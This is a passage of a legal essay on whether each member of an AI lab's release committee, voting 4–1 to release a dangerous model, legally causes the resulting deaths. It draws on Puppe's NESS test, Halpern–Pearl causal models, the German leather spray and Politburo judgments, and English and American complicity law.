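| Three needed, 5–0 | None | 10 | All five yes-votes |
| Five needed, 5–0 | All five yes-votes | 1 | All five yes-votes |

The tests disagree only when there are surplus votes, so a court could use the NESS test in every case without changing the result in cases without them. The test also works for larger bodies. If a nine-member board approves a report by seven votes to two and five are enough, the seven votes form 21 minimal sufficient sets. Each vote belongs to 15 of them, so all seven are causes.

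Physical events can have the same structure. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, imagines a row of dominoes that splits into two identical branches and then joins up again. Either branch alone would have knocked over the domino where they meet, so neither was necessary. According to Simester, both still cause it to fall because an unbroken chain of physical events connects each branch to the result. A's vote can be traced in a similar way. A raised a hand, the chair counted it towards the majority, and staff acted on the decision.

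### Are surplus votes really causes?

Thomas Rotsch, another German criminal lawyer, rejects Puppe's solution and concludes that a surplus vote is not a cause (quoted in Spilgies 2020). Narjes, who wrote his survey as a law student and sides with Puppe, names only Tonio Walter as doubting that surplus votes are causes.

According to Narjes, Rotsch starts from a sufficient set of votes, such as ABC, that does not include D's. Rotsch cannot see how a fourth vote could be a necessary part of a set of only three. Puppe makes D's vote a cause by replacing C with D to form the set ABD. Rotsch thinks she may do this only if she already assumes that D's vote contributed to the result, which would make her argument circular.

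Puppe answers that a vote has to be necessary in only one minimal sufficient set. D's vote is a cause because of ABD, and ABC has no bearing on that. She sees no reason to consider only one sufficient set when several existed, or to forbid the same vote from appearing in more than one. Narjes adds that the votes of A, D and E do not form a sufficient set. If applying the method simply meant assuming that the vote being examined was a cause, E's vote would also be a cause.

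This answers the charge of circularity, because one can list the four sets from the voting rule and each member's vote alone, without any claim about who caused what. Rotsch's argument also depends on treating D's vote as the surplus one, though nothing singles D out. All the members raised their hands together, and A's vote is as superfluous to BCD as D's is to ABC. If being left out of one sufficient set prevented a vote from being a cause, none of the four would be a cause. Rotsch accepts that no surplus vote is a cause by itself, and instead bases the members' liability on their joint failure to stop the decision afterwards, a form of co-perpetration.

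Walter objects that not every yes-vote is a necessary part of every minimal sufficient set. This is true, since ABC does not include D, but the NESS test does not require each vote to be in every set. Narjes replies that a minimal set by definition contains only what it needs, so it cannot contain all four votes. Walter's objection also seems to bring back the but-for test, which Puppe wants to replace. If an act belongs to every set that was sufficient for a result, then without the act no sufficient set is left and the result does not happen, which makes the act a but-for cause.

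Puppe's version differs from the textbook formula about removing votes singly and together, although some critics say she has merely restated it since she too includes some votes and ignores others. The textbook formula makes E, who voted no, a cause unless someone excludes E beforehand. In Puppe's version, E is not a cause because no minimal set needs a no-vote.

### Is a voting rule a causal law?

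Puppe's version requires a general law, and it is less obvious that a committee has one. Walter doubts that any general rule of experience explains how majority decisions come about. Narjes replies that a committee's own rules of procedure provide one. Spilgies thinks that this confuses a voting rule, which prescribes what people should do, with a law of nature, which describes what happens. A single genuine exception proves a law of nature false, but people can break a voting rule without proving anything false. Spilgies concludes that nobody can work out what caused a decision from a rule about how the committee ought to decide.

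Spilgies also rejects Rotsch's conclusion. He argues that the but-for formula cannot discover causes, because a person must already understand the causal connection before they can say what would have happened without the act. A doctor who claims that a patient would have lived without a certain drug must already know what the drug does. Since the formula cannot show that something is a cause, he reasons, it also cannot show that a surplus vote isn't one. He wants lawyers to examine how the actual decision came about and leave aside whether each vote was legally necessary for a majority.

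Spilgies is right that a rule on paper is not enough. A chair might declare a motion carried with two votes out of five, and the lab might release the model. A majority would not then be the cause of the release. But people usually follow the rule. The chair counts the hands and declares the motion carried if there are at least three, and the staff then prepare the launch. This regular practice is a fact about their behaviour that evidence can confirm or refute, and it can serve as the rule of experience that Puppe needs. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove how the committee really worked. This could be difficult with a body like OpenAI's advisory group. If its chair can overrule the other members, three yes-votes do not guarantee a release, and the four sets do not exist.

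The test also requires the elements of a set to be real events, such as votes, that a general law connects with the result. Otherwise, a logical trick can make E count as a cause again. In the 4–1 vote, the statement "if E voted no, then B and C voted yes" is true simply because B and C did vote yes. Together with A's yes-vote and E's no-vote, this statement guarantees a majority. Without E's no-vote it does not, so E's vote appears to be a necessary element of a sufficient set. Puppe can exclude this set because no general law connects E's no-vote with the votes of B and C.

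Timing creates another difficulty. Suppose that members approve releases online and that the system launches the model as soon as it has three approvals. A, B and C approve on Monday, and the model goes live. D, who has not noticed, approves on Tuesday. D's approval cannot have caused Monday's release, but a list of every group of three approvals would still include ABD. Simester discusses the English case of White, who poisoned his mother's milk. She drank it but died of an unrelated heart attack before the poison could work, so White did not kill her. D's late approval resembles the poison. We should therefore count only groups that were complete before the result and led to it. If the committee counts all the votes at the end of a meeting, it does not matter who voted first.

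None of these problems gives A a defence in the original example, where all the members voted together under a rule that the committee followed. Critics also complain that Puppe's theory is hard to understand, and Rotsch asks what justifies it. Puppe thinks lawyers cannot reject a criterion without offering a better one, because a judge has to decide the case. She also opposes letting judges choose among several concepts of causation in the same case, because they could then pick the one that gave the verdict they wanted.

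### The Halpern–Pearl account

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used mathematical models to study causation and reached nearly the same answer for votes. In such a model, each vote is a variable that equals 1 for yes and 0 for no. An equation determines the outcome: the lab releases the AI model if A + B + C + D + E is at least 3. In the example, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4.

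If only A's vote changes, the sum is 3 and the lab still releases the model, so A's vote is not a but-for cause. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition also allows changes to other variables, which can reveal a dependence hidden by their actual values. Suppose D's vote is changed to 0. The sum is then 3 if A votes yes, and the lab releases the model, but 2 if A votes no, and it does not. Because the outcome now depends on A's vote, that vote counts as a cause. The definition limits which changes are allowed. In particular, A's actual vote must still lead to the release after the change, as it does here.

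The same method shows that E's vote was not a cause. E's no-vote could be a cause only if, for some combination of the other votes, the motion would pass if E voted no and fail if E voted yes. No such combination exists, because an extra yes-vote never makes a motion fail. The definition agrees with the NESS test here because changing D's vote to no leaves A, B and C as the only supporters, and ABC is one of Puppe's minimal sets.

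Under the revised definition Halpern proposed in 2015, one can hold other variables only at their actual values but can change several suspected causes together. Changing A's vote alone still does not stop the release, but if A and B both change their votes, the sum falls to 2 and the motion fails. The votes of A and B together are therefore a cause, and A's vote is part of a cause. The same is true of all six pairs of yes-votes.

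The revised definition resembles the textbook formula about removing votes singly and together, but it adds the condition that a group of votes is a cause only if no smaller part of it would have been enough to change the outcome. This excludes the earlier problem group of A, B, C and E, because changing A's and B's votes is enough to stop the release. E's vote adds nothing, so it is never part of a cause, and nobody has to decide in advance that only yes-votes count.

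The choice between Halpern's two definitions could matter in court. A criminal statute usually applies to a person who causes a death, and A's lawyer could argue that someone who supplied only part of a cause did not cause the death. That argument is not available under the NESS test or the 2005 definition, because A's own vote is a cause under both.

### Should the law require causation at all?

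Some writers ask why A's vote has to be a cause at all. Stewart reviews this option along with several theories of causation, without choosing among them. He considers overdetermination a central problem for international criminal law, because few atrocities depend on any one person. About 8,000 airmen took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, and each one's contribution was tiny. International courts require people who commit a crime together to have made an "essential contribution" to it. Stewart argues that this requirement, taken literally, would excuse all the airmen.

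Kutz argues that an accomplice, someone who helps or encourages another person to commit a crime, need not have caused anything. He is replying to the legal philosopher John Gardner, who thinks that wrongdoers must make a difference to the world and that accomplices do so through the people they help. In one of Kutz's examples, a New Zealand case, a man named Larkin overheard some men planning to rob a liquor store and, by his own account, decided to keep watch outside without telling them. The court found that he had arrived too late to be an accomplice, but accepted that keeping watch during the burglary would have made him one, even though the burglars did not know he was there.

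Kutz is mainly concerned with the US government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending harsh interrogation methods after 2001. He thinks officials would probably have carried out much of the abuse even if the lawyers had refused to approve it. The lawyers could then make the same plea as A, but Kutz still regards them as complicit. In his view, causation explains why the law prohibits certain kinds of help, since these generally make crimes more likely. In an individual case, it should be enough that the help could have contributed to the crime. A's vote easily meets this standard, because it could have been the deciding vote.

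There are good reasons not to extend this standard to everyone on a release committee. Accomplice liability requires a principal, the person who commits the crime, and A, B, C and D all did the same thing. It also requires a guilty state of mind directed at the principal's crime. Kutz explains that most American courts require the accomplice to have had the purpose of helping, while English law requires knowledge that the act would tend to help or encourage the crime. A member who carelessly approved a dangerous model had neither that purpose nor that knowledge. If prosecutors no longer had to prove causation or this state of mind, very little would connect that member with the deaths.

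Puppe (2004), in *Wider die fahrlässige Mittäterschaft*, defends the causal requirement for careless defendants. She opposes treating careless people as a group so that prosecutors need not prove what each of them caused. "Everyone fails alone", she writes, meaning that people must answer for harm that their own carelessness caused, but not for other people's carelessness, even if it was just as bad. Civil courts have to decide who should bear a loss that has already occurred, and it may be fairer to place it on a careless defendant than on the victim. But a criminal court inflicts a new harm when it punishes someone, and Puppe thinks it can justify this only by what that person did.

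Simester gives an example of what the requirement protects. Two people, acting independently, each shoot at a third, who dies of a single gunshot wound, and nobody can prove which of them fired the bullet. Under criminal law neither is guilty of the killing, even if both meant to kill. If it were enough that each shot could have killed the victim, both would be guilty, including the one who missed. Simester also thinks causation has to be a fact about the world if it is to help justify liability. If "A caused the deaths" meant only that A ought to be liable for them, it could not be a reason for holding A liable.

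Kutz can reply that the law already punishes attempted crimes and breaches of safety regulations even when they cause no harm. But a person convicted of an attempt is not convicted of killing anyone. A legislature could make it an offence to recklessly approve a dangerous model, so that prosecutors would not have to link A's vote to a death. The name of the offence and the sentence could reflect that A took an unjustified risk with other people's lives.

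Puppe argues that each yes-vote is a cause under the right test, so committee votes need no exception to the causal requirement. Lawyers proposed an exception, she says, because they were using the wrong test. Kutz's argument matters more for people whose help was not part of any sufficient set. For example, if a lab's lawyer wrote a memo defending a release after the chief executive had made the final decision, and nobody relied on it, the memo would not be a cause even under the NESS test. Kutz sees some limited scope for holding people liable for endorsing a crime afterward, but he would still have to show that someone at the lab had committed one.

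## How have courts judged board members who voted together?

Under Puppe's test, A's plea would fail because each yes-vote counts as a cause of the release. Courts that have ruled on similar pleas rejected them for other reasons. The best-known ruling is the *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), or leather spray judgment, by the BGH, Germany's highest court for ordinary criminal cases. The court upheld the convictions of managers who had decided together not to recall a spray that was making customers ill, even though the others might have outvoted any one of them. In a case against former members of East Germany's Politburo, the BGH (2002) rejected a similar defence but gave a different reason.

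### The leather spray case

The company made sprays to care for, waterproof and dye shoes and clothing, and sold them through two subsidiaries. From late autumn 1980 it received reports that people had developed breathing trouble, coughing, nausea, chills and fever after using them. Doctors regularly found fluid in the patients' lungs. Many needed hospital treatment, some of them in intensive care for life-threatening illness, but most recovered fully.

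The company looked for the cause but did not find it. It reversed a recent increase in silicone oil, then removed the silicone ingredient altogether, and in March 1981 returned to an earlier supplier of another ingredient, but the reports continued. In mid-April it stopped making and selling some of the sprays, then resumed a few days later after its own chemists found nothing.

On 12 May 1981 the parent company's four managing directors held a special meeting solely to discuss the injuries. The head of the central laboratory, whom they had called in as "chief chemist", told them that nothing so far suggested the sprays were toxic, so there was no reason for a recall. He proposed commissioning outside tests and improving the warnings on the cans. The directors agreed, and decided to consider a recall, a public warning or a halt to sales only if the tests revealed a "real product defect" or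 a "demonstrable consumer risk". The managing directors of the two subsidiaries then learned of the decision and adopted it for their own companies.

More customers fell ill. The company began a recall only on 20 September 1983, after the federal health office and a federal ministry intervened. Nobody had identified the harmful substance by the time of the judgment.

A regional court in Mainz convicted two of the parent company's directors and the heads of both subsidiaries. One of the remaining two directors had died, and the court had separated the other's case. The court convicted the managers of negligent bodily injury for four injuries that followed a case the company learned of on 14 February 1981. It convicted them of dangerous bodily injury, an intentional offence, for another 38 that followed the May meeting.

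The two directors of the parent company received fines for the negligent injuries and suspended prison sentences of 18 months for the intentional ones. One subsidiary head received a fine and a suspended sentence of one year, and the other only a fine. The regional court also fined the chief chemist for aiding the offence by informing the directors inadequately. The BGH acquitted him and confirmed the managers' penalties, but it counted each manager's negligent injuries as a single offence because one failure to act had caused them all.

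Under German law, a person who sees that harm is possible and accepts it can be guilty of an intentional offence, even without wanting anyone hurt. This is called conditional intent, and the BGH upheld the finding that the managers had acted with it after the May meeting. Conditional intent covers some of what lawyers in English-speaking countries would call recklessness, so a release committee that knowingly accepted a serious danger could face a charge of intentional harm in Germany.

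### "The others would have outvoted me"

The BGH first found that no manager could have ordered a recall alone, because the managers ran the company jointly and decided by majority. The regional court had assumed that each of them could, so the correction strengthened their defence. Each manager was obliged only to do everything possible and reasonable to get the board to decide on a recall.

Prosecutors then had to show that this failure caused the injuries, which involved three questions:

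1. Would the board have ordered a recall?
2. Would the recall have reached the shops in time?
3. Would the shops have obeyed it and kept the sprays from customers?

The regional court had answered the last two questions from the evidence. The first was harder, because the other managers might have blocked a recall that one of them proposed. The BGH acknowledged this doubt about each manager but still held all of them liable. Many German academics favoured asking only whether a manager's efforts would have reduced the risk, but the BGH declined to lower the standard of proof in this way.

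The court reasoned that if the defence worked, each manager could escape liability by pointing to the equally unlawful inaction of the others, and it thought this obviously could not be the law. That is a good reason for wanting the defence to fail, but it does not explain what each manager caused. To explain that, the court used co-perpetration for the 38 intentional injuries and a rule about combined causes for the four negligent ones.

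### How co-perpetration works

Under co-perpetration, people who carry out an offence together are each responsible for what all of them did. The idea is old in German law. Kindhäuser, in *Pflichtverletzung bei gemeinschaftlicher Tatbegehung*, quotes an earlier criminal code that punished each person as a perpetrator when several people jointly carried out a punishable act. Suppose two people agree to rob a bank, and one threatens the cashier while the other takes the money. Neither has done everything that robbery requires, but a court can hold each of them responsible for both the threat and the taking.

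Puppe (2007) explains in *Der gemeinsame Tatplan der Mittäter* that a co-perpetrator answers for a partner's contribution as if it were their own wrongdoing. Lawyers once justified this by saying that each partner used the other as an instrument. They have given up that explanation because a robber does not control an accomplice in that way.

The BGH applied the doctrine to people who had failed to act. The managers had a shared duty to protect customers from the sprays they had put on the market, and they could fulfil it only together, by ordering a recall. At the May meeting the directors unanimously decided not to order one. The court treated this as a joint decision not to fulfil their duty, which made the directors co-perpetrators, each responsible for the others' inaction as well as their own. If they had all acted, a recall would have prevented the later injuries.

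The court also treated the heads of the subsidiaries as co-perpetrators, though it could not establish that they had attended the meeting. Their later approval of the decision was enough, because the injuries in question had not yet occurred. Under German law, a person can become a co-perpetrator while an offence is still going on.

A argues that the motion would have passed even if A alone had switched sides. But if A, B, C and D are co-perpetrators, the court attributes all four yes-votes to A. Without those four votes the motion would have failed, so the but-for test is satisfied.

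### Does co-perpetration presuppose causation?

According to Narjes, Puppe was the first to criticise the court for not establishing what each manager had caused. In her view, the court reasoned in the wrong order, because a person must have contributed causally to an offence before a court can treat them as a co-perpetrator. The court therefore couldn't use that status to supply the missing causal contribution.

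Werner Beulke and Gregor Bachmann, who defended the BGH's approach in 1992, replied that a co-perpetrator's contribution must be essential and belong to their role in the offence, but need not be causal. They may have in mind cases like a lookout at a bank robbery. If no police officer passes the bank, the robbery would have succeeded without the lookout, but many people would still regard the lookout as one of the robbers.

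It is hard to decide what makes a contribution essential. Andreas Hoyer, another German criminal lawyer, argued that nobody can tell whether a contribution is essential without first establishing whether it was causal. As Stewart recounts, the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese warlord Thomas Lubanga in 2012 of crimes involving child soldiers. The majority held that co-perpetrators must have essential tasks, meaning that they could prevent the crime by not performing them. Lubanga's lawyers argued that the soldiers who had made him their leader did not need him. On the majority's definition, A's contribution to a 4–1 vote is not essential, because A could not have stopped the release by voting no, and so co-perpetration would not help the prosecution.

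Christoph Knauer, who wrote a book on collective decisions in criminal law, gives Beulke and Bachmann's position a firmer basis. He reads the German rule on joint commission as requiring only that the contributions together caused the result. The provision on individual perpetrators refers to whoever commits the offence, while the one on co-perpetrators refers to several people committing it jointly. Knauer infers that the legislature meant causation to be assessed for the group as a whole. Each member's vote must still be essential, but he assesses this from the standpoint of someone planning the offence beforehand. From that standpoint, a yes-vote is essential because it makes a majority more likely.

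Knauer avoids one weakness of the theory that substitutes increased risk for causation, because he still requires the prosecution to prove that the group caused the harm and uses risk only to decide who belongs to the group. But his reading of the statute is open to doubt. Narjes cites lawyers who read the provision more modestly, as treating each participant as a perpetrator by a legal fiction. He also reports the criticism that criminal law should not stop focusing on the individual just because it is more practical to consider the group as a whole. If Puppe is right that each surplus vote is a cause anyway, there is also no need to rely on Knauer's reading.

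### Is voting at the same time a common plan?

Co-perpetrators need a common plan, and people can vote the same way without having one. Suppose A, B, C and D separately open the release request, read the test results, and click "approve". Each may expect the others to approve too. Narjes thinks this expectation is only a hope unless the members show each other what they intend. Knauer thinks a tacit understanding is enough, and that the vote itself completes the plan. Narjes replies that this assumes the agreement it is supposed to prove.

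Rotsch shares the doubt. He argues that members who have not agreed anything beforehand form their decision and carry it out at the same moment. For a common plan, they would have to communicate what they know and want, and it is not enough for each to think it possible that the others will vote yes. He therefore looks for the common plan after the vote, in the supporters' understanding that they will not reverse the decision.

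Narjes finds this no easier to defend. People who have just passed a motion by a comfortable majority normally assume that it is valid, so they have no reason to make a further agreement to leave it in place. Rotsch's argument also requires each supporter to have a duty to stop the decision, which he bases on their having created the danger. But he denies that a surplus vote causes the decision, so it is unclear how the person who cast it created any danger.

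There is less doubt about a common plan in the leather spray case than in the online form example. The directors met to discuss a single problem, heard a proposal, and agreed on conditions for reconsidering a recall. The subsidiary heads knew about the directors' decision before approving it. A prosecutor could make a similar case against a release committee that had debated a model together and agreed on a position. Separate approvals in a company's software would be much weaker evidence of a common plan, even if they led to the same release.

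### Careless votes

Co-perpetration is harder to apply to negligence, which would often be the charge against a release committee. If members carelessly approve a dangerous model, their common plan is to release a product, which is not a crime, and they have not agreed to harm anyone.

For the four negligent injuries, the BGH avoided the problem by relying on a principle about people who act independently, rather than calling the managers co-perpetrators. When a result occurs only because several people's contributions combine, each contribution is a cause. The court extended this to failures to act. Since a recall required the managers to cooperate, each one who failed to do their part helped cause the failure to recall. A manager could escape liability only by doing everything possible and reasonable to obtain a recall, and none had taken any initiative.

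The principle fits this board less well than it fits a 3–2 vote, in which the result needs every yes-vote. If a recall needed three of the four votes, inaction by any two directors was enough to block it, but all four failed to act. This surplus inaction raises the same difficulty as surplus votes. Puppe avoids the difficulty and reaches the court's conclusion by applying the NESS test to omissions. She groups just enough omissions to guarantee that there is no recall, and counts each omission in the group as a cause.

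Some German lawyers would prefer to recognise negligent co-perpetration. According to Narjes, they point out that the statute mentions joint commission without restricting it to intentional offences. In their view, only intentional offences require a common decision to commit the crime. For negligent offences, it should be enough that the participants carelessly carried out a shared project, such as launching a product. Knauer adds that dividing a dangerous decision among many people can itself increase the danger, which is a reason to hold them responsible together. That worry is realistic for a committee whose members each assume that somebody else has read the test results closely.

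Opponents reply that a shared project is too loose a connection. If people need not have coordinated towards the harmful result, a court could hold one person responsible for a risk another created just because the two risks coincided. Some careless people are also unaware of the danger, and it is hard to see how they could have jointly decided to accept it. Narjes agrees with the opponents.

Puppe thinks committee votes do not need negligent co-perpetration, but argues that it would make a practical difference in quite different cases. Suppose two friends each carelessly throw away a match, a barn burns down, and nobody can prove whose match started the fire. Under the ordinary rules, neither is guilty of causing the fire by throwing a match. If lighting and throwing matches was their shared project, negligent co-perpetration could make both guilty, including the one whose match went out.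 *Die fahrlässige Mittäterschaft* (2021) discusses a German case about discarded matches in which the court also refused to base a duty to act on the lighting or throwing.

In the matches case, one person may have caused nothing, and the court does not know which one. After a 4–1 committee vote, everyone knows how each member voted, and the dispute is about whether a member's vote counts as causing the release. A court can therefore reject A's plea without accepting negligent co-perpetration, provided it has a causation test that counts surplus votes as causes.

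### The Politburo case

The BGH came closer to such a solution in a case about four unarmed people whom East German border guards shot dead between 1984 and 1989 for trying to reach West Berlin. Prosecutors charged three former members of the Politburo, the ruling party's highest decision-making body, with failing to prevent the killings. A Berlin court acquitted them in July 2000. It accepted that they had a duty to work for a more humane border regime, but East German law required proof that their inaction had caused the deaths, and the court found that this had not been proved.

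The BGH overturned the acquittals and ordered a new trial. It considered the defendants punishable on the facts already found, but did not convict them itself because they had not been able to challenge those findings on appeal. In its view, each should have spoken up in the Politburo and proposed changes. East Germany could have protected fugitives without opening the border. It had posted more guards to seize people by hand during state visits and party congresses, when it wanted to avoid shootings.

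The defendants were in the same position as the managers, because a Politburo member who proposed such a change would probably have been outvoted. The court said a judge should ask what would have happened if *all* the members who wrongly did nothing had done their duty, not what one member's proposal would have achieved. The Politburo would then have ordered a change, the border troops would have obeyed, and the four people would not have died.

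This reasoning comes almost word for word from the part of the leather spray judgment about negligent injuries. The BGH now applied it to intentional killing, although it had relied on co-perpetration for the intentional injuries in the leather spray case. It held that the Politburo members were perpetrators side by side, each responsible for their own failure to act, so it did not need to look for a joint decision. Narjes complains that the court has been inconsistent. But the later approach has the practical advantage that it can cover people who never agreed on anything, without the court having to find a common plan in a vote.

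The court also found support in East German case law. Judges there had held people responsible alongside one another when they neglected the same kind of duty, as when two doctors both failed to operate on a patient in time.

Critics thought it was artificial to assume that the other members would have obeyed the law. Erich Samson argued that only the members who first seemed unwilling to listen should be liable, not those who then gave up. The BGH replied that all the members had an equal duty. Friedrich Dencker compared the court's approach to Gessler's hat, the hat on a pole that passers-by must salute in the legend of William Tell. The comparison suggests that the court was punishing people for omitting an empty gesture. The judges answered that the law has to rest on the assumption that people will obey it, so a defendant can't rely on a prediction that colleagues would have broken it.

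That answer is more persuasive as a rule of fairness than as an account of causation. The court was fairly open about this, saying that a failure to act cannot literally cause anything and calling the connection "quasi-causal". A lawyer defending A could therefore argue that the rule applies only to omissions. A, B, C and D voted for a release, and a court would ordinarily ask what A's act had caused. The prosecution could reply that it would be strange to treat people who voted for a harmful decision more leniently than people who failed to oppose one.

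### How common-law systems reach directors

In England and other common-law countries, prosecutors can charge a director with complicity in someone else's crime. The case then depends on what the director knew and intended, rather than on whether the director's vote was decisive. Cronin explains in *Extending the Individual Liability of Senior Officers for the Crimes of Employees* that since the UK Supreme Court's 2016 decision in Jogee, an accomplice must have intentionally assisted or encouraged the offence. Before Jogee, if people set out to commit one crime together and one of them committed another, English courts could convict the others of the second crime under the doctrine of joint enterprise merely because they had foreseen it. Today, it would be difficult to convict a committee member as an accomplice if the member saw that a model might kill but did not intend to assist any crime.

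In the JF Alford Transport case, many of the company's drivers were falsifying tachographs, which record how long a driver has been at the wheel. The managing director and other senior officers had not made the false records themselves, but prosecutors treated them as accomplices because they knew about the practice and let it continue. Cronin considers the convictions arguably justified on the facts, but thinks they required "an exceptional straining" of the general principles of complicity.

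The legal scholar Glanville Williams had warned in 1990 against treating people as accomplices because they failed to use their control to stop a crime. English courts had convicted a publican as an accomplice for letting customers drink after hours. Williams argued that if failing to use one's control over a place were generally enough to make someone an accomplice, a landowner who unreasonably failed to eject a would-be murderer would be an accessory to the murder. He preferred separate offences of permitting a crime, and Parliament later added such an offence to the tachograph legislation.

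Complicity is easier to establish when directors supply the means of a crime. Stewart mentions the 1946 trial of Bruno Tesch and two others in Hamburg, where a British military court treated company officers as accomplices for selling the poison gas used at Auschwitz. The prosecution did not have to show that the killers could not have obtained gas elsewhere. But it did have a principal crime to connect the sales to, and a release committee's model may harm people without anyone inside or outside the lab committing a crime.

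Some English statutes solve that problem by making the company the principal offender. A senior officer is also guilty if the company committed the offence with the officer's consent or connivance or, under some of them, through the officer's neglect. Cronin defines consent as knowing the facts that make up the offence and agreeing to the conduct. Connivance is tacit agreement, and courts have extended it to officers who deliberately avoid finding out. A director who knowingly votes for a criminal policy has consented to it whether the board approves it by 8–7 or 15–0.

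For neglect, however, the prosecution must prove that the officer's inattention caused the company's offence, so a careless director can argue that the other directors would have gone ahead anyway. In English law, much as in German law, this argument is easiest to answer when directors knew what they were approving and hardest when they were careless.

The Serious Crime Act 2007 goes further by not requiring causation. A person commits an offence by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, believing that someone will commit the crime and that the act will encourage or assist it, even if nobody commits the crime. The academics Jeremy Horder and Gabriele Watts want to extend the rules on consent and connivance to more crimes by employees. Cronin thinks the 2007 Act already achieves most of what they propose. The Act would still not cover a committee member who had no reason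 to think that anyone would commit a crime.

A's plea also fails against a conspiracy charge, because the offence is agreeing to commit a crime, and prosecutors don't have to show that the agreement depended on every member. American federal courts can convict a conspirator of foreseeable crimes that the others commit in pursuit of the agreement, which has an effect similar to co-perpetration. But people who agree to release a product they carelessly believe to be safe have not agreed to commit a crime, so a conspiracy charge cannot replace negligent co-perpetration.

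### How similar is a release committee?

The leather spray managers ran their companies, and the BGH treated the companies' production and sales as the managers' own acts. Many members of release committees do not have that legal position. OpenAI's chief executive is in a comparable position, but an employee on its Safety Advisory Group is not, since the group normally only makes recommendations. The Politburo judgment also weighs against holding junior staff responsible, because the judges thought it very unlikely that they would recognise a similar duty for high officials below the Politburo.

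The spray company's directors each ran a separate department, with one responsible for chemistry and others for purchasing, administration and sales. The court held that repeated injuries from a mass-produced product concerned the whole company, so every director had to act. It did not excuse the others even though one director was so dominant that a decision against his wishes seemed practically impossible. Under this reasoning, a lab's chief executive could not rely simply on safety being another executive's department.

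Neither court faced a divided vote like the one in the five-member example. The directors decided unanimously, and none of the managers sought a recall. In a 4–1 vote, a prosecutor could still argue that the four supporters acted together, but not that the whole committee shared the decision.

The evidence of harm may also be weaker when a committee first releases a model. The Mainz court convicted the managers for injuries that occurred after the company had received reports of people falling ill. Before a first release, a committee may have only test results and warnings from staff. Once people have died, proving that the model was responsible can be harder than it was with the spray. The BGH did not require anyone to identify the harmful substance, but only because the regional court had ruled out every other explanation. The patients had strikingly similar symptoms, and the sprays had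 damaged the lungs of animals in tests. Such evidence is seldom available when someone dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot.

The case is a closer match for a committee that refuses a rollback after reports of harm. The spray company had to reach many shops and rely on them to remove the cans, whereas a lab that hosts its own model can usually withdraw it without anyone else's cooperation. Once prosecutors had dealt with the committee's vote, they would therefore have little difficulty showing that a rollback would have taken effect. If the lab had published the model's weights, prosecutors would probably fail to show this, because a recall could not retrieve the copies.

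## Are members who dissent, abstain or only advise responsible too?

E appears to be in the safest position of the five committee members. Narjes reports that German lawyers largely agree that a vote against a motion does not help cause it to pass. Knauer reaches the same result through co-perpetration, since a member who votes no has not joined the plan. To hold E responsible for the deaths, a prosecutor would have to show that E failed to do something E had a duty to do.

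### What a dissenter may still have to do

A, B, C and D may have a duty to act because they helped create the danger. E did not, so any duty would have to come from E's position. A managing director who votes against a product still helps run the company that sells it. In the leather spray case, the BGH expected each manager to do everything possible and reasonable to obtain a recall, and a single no-vote might not be enough. An employee on an advisory group has less power and probably a weaker duty.

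German lawyers disagree about whether E must keep arguing after losing the vote. Narjes notes that people can be punished for an omission only if they had a real possibility of preventing the harm. He doubts that members have a duty to ask colleagues to reverse a decision that has just passed with more votes than it needed. The BGH was stricter in the Politburo judgment, where it did not let the defendants rely on a prediction that their colleagues would have ignored them. E can avoid this dispute by going to someone with more authority than the committee, such as the board at OpenAI, which can reverse a release decision.

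In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), a civil case, the New Jersey Supreme Court described what a dissenting director should do. Lillian Pritchard was a director of her family's reinsurance brokerage, and her sons had taken millions of dollars of its clients' money. She had never read the company's accounts, and she resigned only shortly before it went bankrupt. The court held her estate liable. It explained that directors can usually escape liability by objecting, having their dissent recorded and trying to persuade the others. In more serious cases, they may have to consult a lawyer, resign or threaten to sue.

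Resigning would separate E from the committee's later decisions, but it would do little for the model's users. E would lose the right to propose a rollback and would probably lose access to the incident reports. If E does resign, sending the board a letter that explains the danger is more useful than leaving quietly.

The law seldom requires a dissenter to tell the authorities. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Both duties fall on the company, so a prosecutor would need another basis for charging E with staying silent.

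### When company law treats silence as agreement

Many American states base their company laws on the Model Business Corporation Act, which treats a director who is present when the board takes a decision as having agreed to it. Directors can avoid this by objecting to the meeting itself as soon as they arrive, by having their dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or by giving written notice of their dissent or abstention before the meeting ends or immediately afterwards. A director who voted yes cannot dissent later under the Act's rule.

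Italy's Civil Code is stricter in one respect. A director who was not at fault escapes liability by having the dissent recorded without delay and immediately giving written notice to the chair of the company's board of auditors, which supervises the directors.

These rules concern directors' civil liability, often to their own company, and a release committee made up of employees is not a board. But an investigator could similarly take E's silence as agreement, so E should ask the chair to record the objection and the reasons for it.

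### Abstaining

Whether abstaining helps to pass a motion depends on how the committee counts votes. If a release needs three yes-votes out of five, an abstention has the same effect as a no-vote. But many bodies count only the votes cast. Suppose A and B vote yes, E votes no, and C and D abstain. The motion passes two to one. If either C or D had voted no, the vote would have tied and the motion would have failed, so each abstention is a but-for cause of the release.

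Under the NESS test, abstentions can count as causes even when neither was decisive. Suppose A, B and C vote yes, while D and E abstain. If D alone had voted no, the motion would still have passed by three votes to one. But the yes-votes of A and B, together with the two abstentions, guarantee that the motion passes even if C votes no. Without D's abstention, passage is no longer guaranteed, because C and D could both vote no, producing a tie. D's abstention is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set.

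Abstaining is an omission, so D cannot be guilty of it without a duty to act. According to Narjes, Puppe accepts that an abstention can be a cause when the member had such a duty. Knauer disagrees because someone who abstains, like someone who votes no, has not voted for the plan. His argument is persuasive if D abstained because of a conflict of interest and took no part in the discussion, but weaker if D had read the test results, believed the model was dangerous and abstained to avoid a quarrel.

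Another objection, which Narjes attributes to the German lawyer Weißer, is that one member's vote for the proper decision cannot prevent the improper one. Puppe regards this as the but-for test in another form and rejects it for the same reasons.

Under California's Corporations Code, a director who attends a meeting and abstains from a vote on an unlawful payment to shareholders is considered to have approved it. The rule covers only certain financial decisions, but it shows that a legislature can prevent directors from avoiding responsibility by abstaining.

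### Staying away

An absent member usually contributes even less than one who abstains, although someone who stays away to avoid hearing bad news may still be at fault. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors can be liable for unlawful dividends even if they missed the meeting that approved them, unless they have a dissent entered in the minutes immediately after learning of the decision. The heads of the leather spray company's subsidiaries could not rely on absence, because they adopted the parent company's decision when they learned of it.

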